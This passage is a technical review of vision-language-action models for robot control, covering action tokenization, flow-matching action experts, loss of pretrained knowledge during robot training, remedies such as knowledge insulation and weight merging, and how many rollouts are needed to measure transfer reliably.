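A VLM produces text one token at a time, but a robot arm needs numbers. Google's RT-2 (2023) and the open-source OpenVLA (2024) therefore represent movements as tokens. They divide the range of each number into bins and assign each bin a token, usually one that rarely occurs in text. If an arm can move up to 5 cm either way along an axis in one step, and there are 256 bins, each bin covers about 0.4 mm. OpenVLA outputs seven of these tokens per time step: three for the hand's translation, three for its rotation and one for the gripper (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026, *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*). The model can then be trained by ordinary next-token prediction, with the tokens for the recorded movement as the correct output.

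At 50 steps a second, one second of movement takes 350 tokens. FAST (2025) compresses them by rewriting the path of each coordinate as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the size of each wave so that tiny ones become zero, and merging common combinations into single tokens. Even so, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, a VLA that uses these tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement.

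Their company, Physical Intelligence, took another route with π0 (2024), which attaches a smaller network, the action expert, to the VLM. The expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion policies described earlier. During training, a recorded movement $a$ and random noise $\omega$ go into a mixture with a random proportion $\tau$:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

The expert must then predict $\omega - a$ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. If the recorded movement is 2 mm, the noise is −1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the expert should output −3. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and subtracts its predictions in small steps, which in this example moves the value from −1 to 2. The expert reads the VLM's internal features at every layer. Because the expert is small, π0 can choose new movements about 10 times a second, compared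 with 1.3 times for VLAs that generate tokens.

These designs differ in what happens to the pretrained weights:

| Model | Form of the output | The VLM's weights during robot training |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, OpenVLA | One token per number | Change |
| π0-FAST | Compressed tokens | Change |
| π0 | Movements from an action expert | Change, driven by the errors of an initially random expert |
| SmolVLA | Movements from an action module | Stay frozen |
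| π0.5 | Movements from an action expert | Change in two phases, with compressed tokens first and the expert added later |
| π0.6 | Movements from an action expert | Change to fit compressed tokens, but shielded from the expert's errors |

### How much the VLM contributes

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on what the VLM contributes by turning 24 VLMs into robot policies with the same simple design. Nine were VLMs as released, and the others were versions with extra training. Each VLM got one extra input token and a small network that turned the VLM's output at that token into a chunk of movements, which added less than 1 percent to the number of weights. They then trained all the weights on robot recordings. The policy received a single camera image and no readings from the robot's joints, so it had to rely on the VLM's vision.

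The policies were tested in three simulators. In Calvin, the policy trains in three scenes and must then carry out five instructions in a row in a fourth. Its score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5. For SimplerEnv, the policy trains on recordings of a real WidowX arm and then attempts four tasks in simulation. The third test, LIBERO-10, is LIBERO's suite of ten long tasks.

For three of the VLMs, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights on Calvin and SimplerEnv:

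| VLM | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| Paligemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

On SimplerEnv this puts $\mathcal{T}$ between 29 and 41 points, much larger than most of the gains from stand-alone image encoders. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and the scratch networks had billions of weights and used training settings chosen for pretrained models. A much smaller network with its own settings might have done better, as Hansen and colleagues' shallow network did against frozen image encoders. The result shows that a network of this size needs pretraining, but it doesn't show that a VLA beats every policy one could train on the same recordings.

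### Good answers, poor control

If pretraining matters this much, one might expect a better VLM to make a better robot. Zhang and colleagues compared each VLM's scores on question-answering benchmarks with the success of the policy built on it. The two rose together on Calvin but showed no apparent relation on SimplerEnv or LIBERO-10. Five of the nine released VLMs show the pattern:

| VLM | Trained weights | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-10 |
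|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Paligemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and a close second on LIBERO-10. The largest was never first.

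The SimplerEnv ranking is uncertain. Each score rests on 96 attempts, which leaves a sampling error of about 5 points, and Zhang and colleagues report the best of several saved versions of each policy. KosMos-2 leads only because of the cube-stacking task, where it succeeded in 29 percent of 24 attempts and seven of the other eight VLMs never did. On the remaining three tasks it averaged 71 percent, behind Qwen3VL-8B's 78. The question-answering scores are also not directly comparable, because those for KosMos-2 and the two Paligemma models come from different benchmarks than the Qwen models' scores. The lack of a clear relation outside Calvin is still informative, because a strong one would probably have shown up despite this much noise.

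KosMos-2 specializes in grounding, which means locating the thing a phrase refers to. This might explain its success, since exact position is what robot policies most often seem to need from image encoders. However, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL models extra training on seven kinds of task that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing at a target, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The models improved at these tasks, by about 20 percent on pointing and 60 percent on the robot questions, but none of the resulting policies beat the one built on the original VLM, and most were slightly worse and more variable. They ran this test only on Calvin, where KosMos-2 was weakest, so we can't tell from it whether grounding helped elsewhere. Stulp and colleagues cite several studies in which training a VLM in spatial reasoning did improve robot control.

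A more elaborate action module didn't make up for the VLM's weaknesses either. In the same set-up, π0, which is built on Paligemma-1, scored 3.509 on Calvin, compared with 3.506 for Paligemma-1 with the simple head.

### Freezing the vision encoder

Zhang and colleagues then froze only the VLM's vision encoder and trained everything else as before:

| VLM | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, vision frozen | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, vision frozen |
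|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| Paligemma-1 | 3.506 | 0.495 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

With its vision weights frozen, Paligemma-1 did worse on Calvin than the same network trained from random weights (1.129). This is negative transfer, even though the same pretrained weights gave a large gain when they were all trainable. Too few trainable weights can't explain the drops from freezing, because the 7B model still had 7.6 billion, twice as many as the fully trained 3B model that beat it. Low image resolution doesn't explain them either. Raising it from 224 to 768 pixels on Calvin barely changed the performance of the fully trained policies and slightly widened their lead over the frozen ones.

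Freezing the word embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual side is the bottleneck and the language side is less critical. But the embeddings are only a small part of the language side, so this experiment doesn't show that the rest of the language model could stay frozen.

One could still suspect an artefact of simulation. A VLM sees mostly real photographs in pretraining, so its encoder might need training only to cope with computer graphics. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict compressed action tokens from real images of a real arm. They did this once with the vision encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and then built policies on the results and ran them in SimplerEnv:

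| Preliminary training on real robot actions | Policy with vision frozen | Policy with vision trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language side only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language side and vision encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

The frozen policy gained 18 points even though the encoder saw no simulated images in this preliminary training, so learning to cope with graphics can't be the only reason encoders need training. The language side also can't make up for features the encoder doesn't supply, since training it alone brought no gain.

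Zhang and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence of a mismatch between the features that help in answering questions and those that help in controlling an arm. But the preliminary training used the same recordings as the policy training, so the encoder may have adapted to that arm, camera and set of kitchens more than to control in general. Training the encoder on the same real images without the actions would separate the two explanations. In a similar test, they gave the model extra question-answering training on images from these recordings, which didn't help, but they evaluated it only on Calvin.

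None of these experiments used a physical robot. Zhang and colleagues chose simulators so that others could reproduce the results. They argue that the mismatch would also appear on real arms, but they haven't tested this. Driess and colleagues tested a frozen VLM on real robots, training only the action expert. The policy folded no shirts, and they conclude that features from web pretraining are insufficient for control.

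### What robot training destroys

The weights therefore have to change, and changing them can make the model lose abilities it had. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave standard question-answering tests to VLAs and to the VLMs they were built from. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photographs, OpenVLA's source model scored 42.5 and OpenVLA scored 0. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop on VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. PaliGemma scored 53.8, while two VLAs built on it, π0-FAST and π0.5, scored 9.9 and 8.2.

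An untrained action expert can cause some of this damage. Its early errors are nearly random, and training passes them back into the VLM, much as a new random head distorts good features in Kumar and colleagues' linear networks. But OpenVLA has no action expert and suffered as much damage. Long training on recordings that contain only movements does nothing to preserve a model's other abilities.

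A model that scores zero on a written test may have lost only the ability to write, which a robot doesn't need. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, therefore had VLAs answer by moving. In their simulated tests, two pictures lie on a table, and the arm must put a cube on the one that answers the question, for instance the picture of a particular celebrity. They built 1,720 questions in 12 categories and ran each twice, swapping the pictures the second time, so that a model that always chose the left picture would score 50 percent.

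All the VLAs did well on colour, with 82 to 91 percent correct, and several did well on shape. On most other subjects, including emotions, traffic signs, time and living things, they scored at or near chance. The exception was Magma, which scored 94 percent on celebrities and 88 percent on public information signs, though it too failed at counting and symmetry. OpenVLA scored 50 percent on celebrities, while its source VLM scored 99 percent when it answered in text.

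The comparison with the source VLMs is rough, because the VLMs had to say whether and where they saw a given picture, while the policies had to move a cube. It fails for π0, because its source, PaliGemma, scored at chance in all 12 categories, even colour, where π0 scored 86 percent. PaliGemma clearly couldn't handle the test format, so this evidence doesn't show that π0's failures in other categories come from forgetting.

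Kachaev and colleagues also looked for the missing knowledge inside the VLAs by training a linear classifier on each layer's features to identify the correct side. For π0, the best layer in the VLM part gave 65 percent accuracy and the best layer in the action expert gave 55 percent (chance is 50). The middle layers generally encoded the correct side better than the layers closest to the action output. Some knowledge thus survives robot training without affecting what the arm does, so a remedy has to restore both the lost knowledge and its influence on the arm's actions.

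### Three remedies

Driess and colleagues' remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the VLM and the action expert together but on different signals. The VLM learns to predict compressed action tokens while continuing to train on ordinary image-and-text data. The expert learns flow matching from the VLM's features, but its gradients do not reach the VLM's weights. *FineART* (2026) explains that this changes which weights receive a training signal, not what the model computes, so the expert still has access to everything the VLM has learned. Driess and colleagues point out that this shielding makes sense only if the VLM also learns to predict actions, since otherwise it amounts to freezing the VLM.

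The tests of insulation used real robot arms that cleared tables, folded shirts and put kitchen items in drawers. In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated model followed the instruction. The insulated model also performed best on the drawer task, which took place in a home absent from the training data. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level at clearing tables. Insulation requires about 20 percent more computation per step, but the model learns fast enough to need less computation overall.

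The benefit of insulation varies. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the differences may be due to chance. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model scored 85.8 percent, about the same as π0's 85.2. A model without insulation could also follow instructions well when its VLM continued training on image-and-text data, so insulation and this training can partly substitute for each other. Driess and colleagues describe instruction following as still far from perfect, probably because scenes in the training data often reveal the task.

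The same group developed both π0 and its remedy, but *LabVLA* (2026) reports the same problem in a VLA for scientific laboratories. There too, training the VLM on the expert's errors made its features less reliable, and its developers adopted insulation. Most evidence for the recipe comes from training on large mixtures of robot data. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) raises the question of whether the recipe also preserves knowledge when a group fine-tunes on its own narrow task, as the mug-hanging group would.

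Hancock and colleagues change the data instead of the flow of errors. Their model, VLM2VLA, writes movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". A VLM already assigns such text much higher probability than it assigns to rarely used tokens. They used Google's Gemini model to relabel a collection of real-arm recordings in this form, dividing each into subtasks, rough motion plans and movements. They then trained a 12-billion-weight VLM with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen. The trained model kept most of its question-answering ability, scoring 64.9 on TextVQA, down from 68.9 before training.

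A control version of VLM2VLA, trained the same way but with rare tokens for the digits, kept its question-answering ability about as well (64.2 on TextVQA), so LoRA preserved that ability. The choice of tokens mattered when the arm had to use the model's knowledge. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who never appears in the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 percent of 30 attempts and the control version in 30 percent. This agrees with Kachaev and colleagues' finding that a model can retain knowledge without using it to act.

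VLM2VLA is too limited to hang a mug. Each cycle of action generation took a median of 6.1 seconds, a separate Gemini model was needed to check whether each subtask was complete, and its movements included no rotation. OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, did better on simple tasks that resembled the training recordings.

Aissi and colleagues repair a VLA after the fact, by merging its weights with those of the original VLM. For each layer they take the difference between the two sets of weights and split it into separate directions of change, $u_k v_k^\top$, each with a size $\sigma_k$. The merged layer is

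$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, is the share of each change to keep. The merged model is the VLM when every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the VLA when every $\alpha_k$ is 1. Aissi and colleagues learn about 380,000 of these shares for a model with 3 billion weights, so that the merged model captions images like the VLM and controls the robot like the VLA.

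| Model | VQAv2 score | Success on three LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 28.9 | 71% |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91% |
| π0.5, merged | 48.7 | 90% |

A cruder blend, which kept 90 percent of every change in π0-FAST, cut its success to between 5 and 17 percent, although Neyshabur and colleagues could freely blend two networks fine-tuned for the same task. The learned changes are also spread across many directions. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 largest directions per layer, the robot never succeeded. It succeeded 64 percent of the time with 256 directions and needed 1,024 to pass 90 percent. Turning a VLM into a policy is evidently not the small correction along a few directions that some solvable models of fine-tuning describe.

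Merging takes the least compute of the three remedies and needs no retraining of either model. But Aissi and colleagues tested it only in simulation, using merging data from the same benchmark as their main robot tests. They measured the recovered knowledge through text, and nobody has shown that a robot running the merged model acts on that knowledge. Insulation has the best evidence on physical robots, and writing actions as language has the clearest evidence that web knowledge can guide a robot in an unfamiliar task.

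### High-level and low-level transfer

In their survey, He and Xu conclude that transfer from web-trained models is strongest for recognizing objects, connecting words to things and breaking a task into steps. It is weakest for dynamics, contact and low-level control, probably because web data record neither forces nor contact. Stulp and colleagues arrive at a similar split by sorting robot skills into layers. VLMs supply the upper layers, where a person specifies a task in words or goals, while the lower layers, which reproduce particular movements, are learned from robot recordings. π0.5, for example, turns "clean the bedroom" into subtasks such as "pick up the pillow" before it chooses any movement. According to Stulp and colleagues, popular VLAs train on tens of thousands of hours of robot data, so their motor skill can hardly come from the web.

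*GAE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test because it separates the two levels. The VLM only marks a few points in space for the hand to pass through. A separate network, pretrained on 150,000 robot trajectories and then frozen, turns these points into movement using a 3D scan of the scene. When the researchers removed that network and steered the arm straight along the VLM's points, simple tasks in uncluttered scenes still went reasonably well. Overall, however, they report that this worked substantially worse than the full system and was inadequate for stacking and insertion into tight spaces. The VLM could indicate where to go, but the fine adjustment had to come from training on robot movements.

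Reports on the newest physical robots mostly fit the pattern:

- π0.5 cleaned rooms for minutes at a time in homes it had never seen, after training on a mixture of robot and web data. In Driess and colleagues' tests, practice on image-and-text data also proved particularly important when a mobile robot had to put unfamiliar objects in a drawer.
- A later version, π*0.6, roughly doubled its throughput and halved its failures on its hardest tasks by learning from its own attempts and from human corrections. This was motor skill gained from robot experience, without more web data.
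- Gemini Robotics 1.5, from Google, reasons in words between actions and transfers motions among three kinds of robot.
- π0.7 (2026) can control new robot bodies without demonstrations on them. It also generates pictures of the next subgoal, as *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes.

The result for π0.7 weakens Stulp and colleagues' remark that evidence of VLAs working on new robots without further training is scarce. It doesn't contradict He and Xu's pattern, which concerns knowledge from the web, because the skills that moved between bodies came from other robots. Results from web video challenge that pattern more directly. V-JEPA 2 learned to predict what happens next from over a million hours of internet video. With less than 62 hours of robot interaction added, it could plan picking and placing on arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Video shows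 things moving, which photographs and captions do not, so some knowledge of dynamics seems to transfer, though video still lacks contact forces.

The claim that object recognition transfers holds for VLAs that continue training on images and text, and for simple properties such as colour. Kachaev and colleagues tested several widely used models and found that little else carried over. The better performers had usually continued that training, but InternVLA-M1, one of the models that had, was still near chance on most subjects. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the better results to that training alone.

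No study in either survey measures both halves on one scale, for example by holding the demonstrations fixed and comparing how much web pretraining helps with choosing the right mug and with seating its handle on the hook. For the mug-hanging group, the VLM is most likely to supply the choice of mug and the response to the typed instruction. The wrist angle and the timing of contact would have to come from the 100 demonstrations, or from a VLA already trained on other robots. The group should also let the vision encoder train, although the experiments that favour this used far more than 100 recordings.

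## How to tell whether transfer helped a robot

Since no theory predicts $\mathcal{T}$ for a robot, the mug-hanging group has to measure it by comparing the failure rates of a pretrained policy and one trained from scratch on the arm. A measured gain can come from an unfair comparison instead of pretraining, or from luck when there are only 10 or 20 rollouts.

### What a comparison must hold fixed

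Both policies should learn from the same target demonstrations. This is hard to arrange because the pretraining data may already contain the target task. If a VLA's pretraining data include recordings of robot arms hanging mugs, the policy built from it has had more target data than the scratch policy, and its lead may only show that extra demonstrations help. Stulp and colleagues recommend documenting what the pretraining data cover, but they are unsure whether anyone can still tell which objects are new to a model trained on thousands of kinds.

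In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute team pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot recordings, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared each with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. The team tested tasks from the pretraining data and new tasks separately. On the new tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better overall. For setting a breakfast table with real arms, fine-tuning on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat training from scratch on all of them. The transfer here was from other robot tasks, so the result doesn't show what web photographs contribute.

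The two policies should also share an architecture. If a VLA with 3 billion weights beats a small policy trained from scratch, the gain may come from its size as well as its pretraining. But the VLM experiments showed that a network that large can be a weak baseline when trained from scratch, so the group should also run the best small policy it can train on its own data.

Unequal tuning can make pretraining seem to help when it doesn't. Suppose every version of the pretrained and scratch policies succeeds 60 percent of the time. A group tries five learning rates for the pretrained policy, gives each version 20 rollouts and reports the best score, but trains the scratch policy only once. The best of the five scores will average 14.5 successes out of 20, so the pretrained policy will seem to have gained about 12 percentage points. Using the same settings for both policies isn't always fair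 either. In simulation, the TRI team found that removing motionless frames from the start of demonstrations improved the scratch policies but made the pretrained policy worse before fine-tuning. The team also found that choices such as how to rescale the data often mattered more than changes to the architecture or algorithm.

The test protocol can matter just as much. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, froze a pretrained robot policy and trained a small "editor" network to correct its movements on 112 simulated tasks. On 18 other tasks, three versions of the editor raised the success rate from 23.3 percent to between 50.0 and 57.6 percent. In those tests, the base policy carried out five actions before looking at the scene again, instead of its usual eight. With the usual eight, it succeeded 41.2 percent of the time without an editor, and the editors'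 advantage shrank from 27–34 percentage points to 7–17.

Huang and colleagues also show how an average can hide harm. They ran the base policy and the edited policy from the same starting positions and compared the outcomes of each pair of attempts. With one editor, the edited policy succeeded where the base policy failed in 36.8 percent of the 1,800 pairs, but failed where the base policy succeeded in 10.2 percent, for a net gain of about 27 points. Rerunning the base policy turned 2.0 percent from success to failure, so chance explains only a small part of the harm.

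Physical tests add problems that simulators don't have. If the group tests the scratch policy on Monday and the pretrained one on Tuesday, the light may have changed, and the operator may have learned where to put the mug so that the arm succeeds. The TRI team's operators did not know which policy they were running. They ran every policy from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next, and they matched positions by overlaying a reference photograph on the live camera image. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the rollouts and disagreed about success in 2.3 percent of them. Results can also depend on when a rollout ends. On the task of turning a mug right side up, the real robots succeeded more often than the simulated ones, partly because operators let them keep trying after the simulator would have stopped.

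Several studies had found that flow-matching policies trained from scratch improve if they generate movements from a starting point closer to the right movement than random noise. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds for fine-tuning, using the same task, data, architecture, optimizer and number of training steps for every starting point. A starting point about three times closer to the recorded movements raised success in training from scratch, but it did no better than random noise in fine-tuning a pretrained policy. Over 100,000 simulated and 1,250 real rollouts, they found at most a possible benefit when fine-tuning data were very scarce. The mug group therefore can't assume that a technique that helps a policy trained from scratch will also help a pretrained one.

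### A census of transfer claims

He and Xu checked how often robotics papers make a controlled comparison. They took one central transfer claim from each of 185 papers and graded the evidence for it on a five-level scale:

| Grade | What the paper reports for its claim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A working system, with nothing to compare it to | 1 |
| E1 | A comparison with outside results, or with a system that had different hardware, tests or training budget | 3 |
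| E2 | The researchers' own comparison, in which more than the transferred part differs | 36 |
| E3 | A comparison in which only the transferred part differs, with the same target budget and tests | 130 |
| E4 | The same as E3, plus the number of trials or training runs and the spread of the results | 15 |

In 145 papers, or 78 percent, the comparison isolated what was transferred. Only 15 of these also reported a spread, such as a confidence interval or the result of each training run. For transfer from the web to robots, which is the mug group's case, 30 of 45 papers isolated what was transferred and four reported a spread. For transfer between tasks, 36 of 38 papers isolated it.

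He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. They counted a study as a replication only if it repeated the same comparison under closely matched conditions and shared no authors with the original, so using a method successfully on another robot did not qualify. They searched only their own collection of papers up to July 2026, so replications may exist elsewhere.

He and Xu selected the papers for a critical survey instead of sampling them, so the percentages don't estimate how the whole field behaves. One person did the main grading and gave the lower grade when a report was unclear. A team that reported no spread may still have repeated its runs. The grades also don't measure how large or realistic an effect is, so a real-robot study graded E3 can be more useful than a simulated one graded E4. The share of E2 papers rose from 7 percent in 2017–2021 to 26 percent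 in 2022–2026, but He and Xu do not conclude that standards fell, partly because the later papers contain many more claims about transfer from the web.

### How many rollouts it takes

Suppose the scratch policy hangs the mug in 12 of 20 attempts and the pretrained policy in 15 of 20. The measured gain is 15 points, but two equally good policies with 27 successes between them would differ by at least this much half the time by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well, is 39 to 78 percent for the scratch policy and 53 to 89 percent for the pretrained one. The true $\mathcal{T}$ could plausibly be anywhere from −13 to +40 points.

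The number of rollouts needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference between equal policies at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. With a scratch policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time:

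| True success rate of the pretrained policy | Rollouts needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 350 |
| 65% | about 1,470 |

Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time from one that succeeds 70 percent of the time takes nearly 12 hours of robot time in total, at a minute per rollout. Published tests are usually far smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that 89 reported experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of those don't give the number of attempts, and among papers that give a number per task or condition, the most common is 10. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that 10 attempts leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent. The TRI team ran 50 real rollouts per policy for each task and condition, and warns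 of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Comparing two policies takes fewer trials when both are tested from the same starting positions, because neither can get an easier set by luck. If the policies get different results from 30 percent of the positions, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap. By the same method, a 10-point gap takes about 230 pairs. The 30 percent is an assumption, since robotics papers rarely report how often two policies disagree.

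Giving partial credit reduces the number of trials needed to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) averages a graded score for each policy, so that dropping the mug at the hook counts for more than never reaching it. According to the survey, one gap between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish and only 18 with a continuous score. But the score must reflect what the group wants, because a policy can earn a good average by reaching the hook every time and never hanging the mug.

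More rollouts don't remove the randomness of training. The TRI team's intervals apply only to the networks it trained, and another training run on the same data would have produced different ones. In Huang and colleagues' work, retraining one editor from a different random seed lowered its success on new tasks by 12 points, more than the gap the mug group hopes to detect. To attribute a gain to pretraining, the group would have to train each policy several times and divide its rollouts among the resulting versions.

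A run without failures only puts an upper limit on a policy's failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 100 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.03. A perfect run of 100 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. Both limits hold only for conditions like those in the test, with the same range of mugs, lighting and starting positions.

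### Cheaper and broader tests

Simulation is the obvious way to get more rollouts. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, the source of the SimplerEnv tests. SIMPLER's rankings of policies mostly matched those from the real robots, and they agreed with real performance much better than prediction error on held-out demonstrations did.

Simulated and real success rates can correlate highly even when the simulator ranks the policies badly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and doesn't check their order. SIMPLER therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation. This measure finds, for each policy, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that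 the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages those gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 75 and 30 percent of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps the best two, which is a harmless mistake, the measure is about 3 points. If it reverses the whole order, the measure is about 48.

A simulator can rank policies well and still get their real success rates wrong. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a test in which one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones at the same task. The test came from AutoEval, a system in which a real arm resets the scene and scores its own attempts. AutoEval ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours with three human interventions, but it records only success or failure and does not vary the conditions.

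In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different laboratories choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies, and record which did better. More than 600 of these paired tests produced a ranking of seven general-purpose policies. The tests cover more situations than one laboratory could, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the ranking has no confidence intervals. Like most of the encoder comparisons, RoboArena does not estimate $\mathcal{T}$.

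Other suites measure how well policies handle change. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) alters one factor of a simulated scene at a time, then all of them at once. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, single changes cut success by a third to a half, and the combination cut it by more than three quarters. Each policy had only one training seed and one evaluation seed, so we can't tell how large the drop would be after another training run. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) presents STAR-Gen, which sorts changes by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot must move. Its two case studies used more than 1,600 real trials on 14 kinds of change, or about 115 trials per kind, shared among all the policies tested. That is enough to find large weaknesses but not differences of 10 points.

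### What the missing theory costs

Without a theory, a group must run these trials whenever it makes a choice, starting with which demonstrations to collect. The mug group could record all 100 in one kitchen with one mug, or five in each of 20 kitchens with different mugs. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that adding environments and objects improved a policy in new settings far more than adding demonstrations of the same ones. Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects. This favours the 20 kitchens, but, as with scaling laws for language models, somebody must train policies before the law can be fitted.

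The kind of variety matters too. He and Xu argue that variety helps when it matches what will vary in use, a hypothesis they leave for others to test. If every customer has the same kitchen but different mugs, visiting 20 kitchens may waste effort. The task-diversity bound supports this advice in general terms, but the group can't calculate $\nu$ for either plan.

A group that pretrains on several robot datasets must also decide how much weight to give each one. *Re-Mix* (2024) sets the weights automatically, emphasizing the datasets on which the policy's imitation loss stays high. Its policies performed 38 percent better than those trained with naive balancing and 32 percent better than those trained with weights chosen by human experts. Training on a quarter of the data, selected with these weights, gave competitive results. The gap between the automatic and expert weights suggests that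 people are poor judges of which robot data will be useful. But *Re-Mix* relies on imitation loss, which can be a poor predictor of how well a policy performs in rollouts, and its developers still had to test the weights on real robot arms.

Choosing a backbone, the pretrained network on which the policy is built, takes even more testing. Studies of image encoders and VLMs have found no property that reliably predicts success on a new robot. Comparing five backbones and a scratch policy, with 350 rollouts each, takes 2,100 rollouts, or 35 hours on the arm, for one task and one training run per policy. The best policy then needs fresh rollouts, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the true success rate. He and Xu suggest a small pilot that trains the transferred policy and a tuned scratch policy on several amounts of target data that the group could realistically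 collect. The pilot would show whether pretraining gives the group a better final policy or only reduces the number of demonstrations it needs, though a small pilot can detect only large differences.

Safety in a new setting is the hardest thing to establish with trials. Suppose a policy completes 100 laboratory rollouts without a failure, which limits its failure rate there to about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If 10 percent of the situations in a customer's kitchen are unlike any in the test, and the policy fails in all of them, its failure rate in the kitchen could be nearly 13 percent. In practice, nobody knows the share of unfamiliar situations beforehand. Testing with more objects helps, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that estimating the success rate on unfamiliar objects to within 10 percentage points requires about 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers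 it found that state how many unseen objects they tested, half used ten or fewer.

Pretraining can also add dangers. Jaquier and colleagues warn that negative transfer could make a robot behave in ways that damage it or its surroundings, and they cite a quadrotor that flew worse with a model learned on a different quadrotor than with a controller that used no such model. Some engineers add a reachability shield, which overrides commands that could lead to an unsafe state. According to He and Xu, this gives partial protection, because it can't certify a general-purpose policy after an arbitrary update. Each time the mug group fine-tunes its policy, the result is a new network, and the 100 successful rollouts of the old one no longer put an upper bound on the failure rate.
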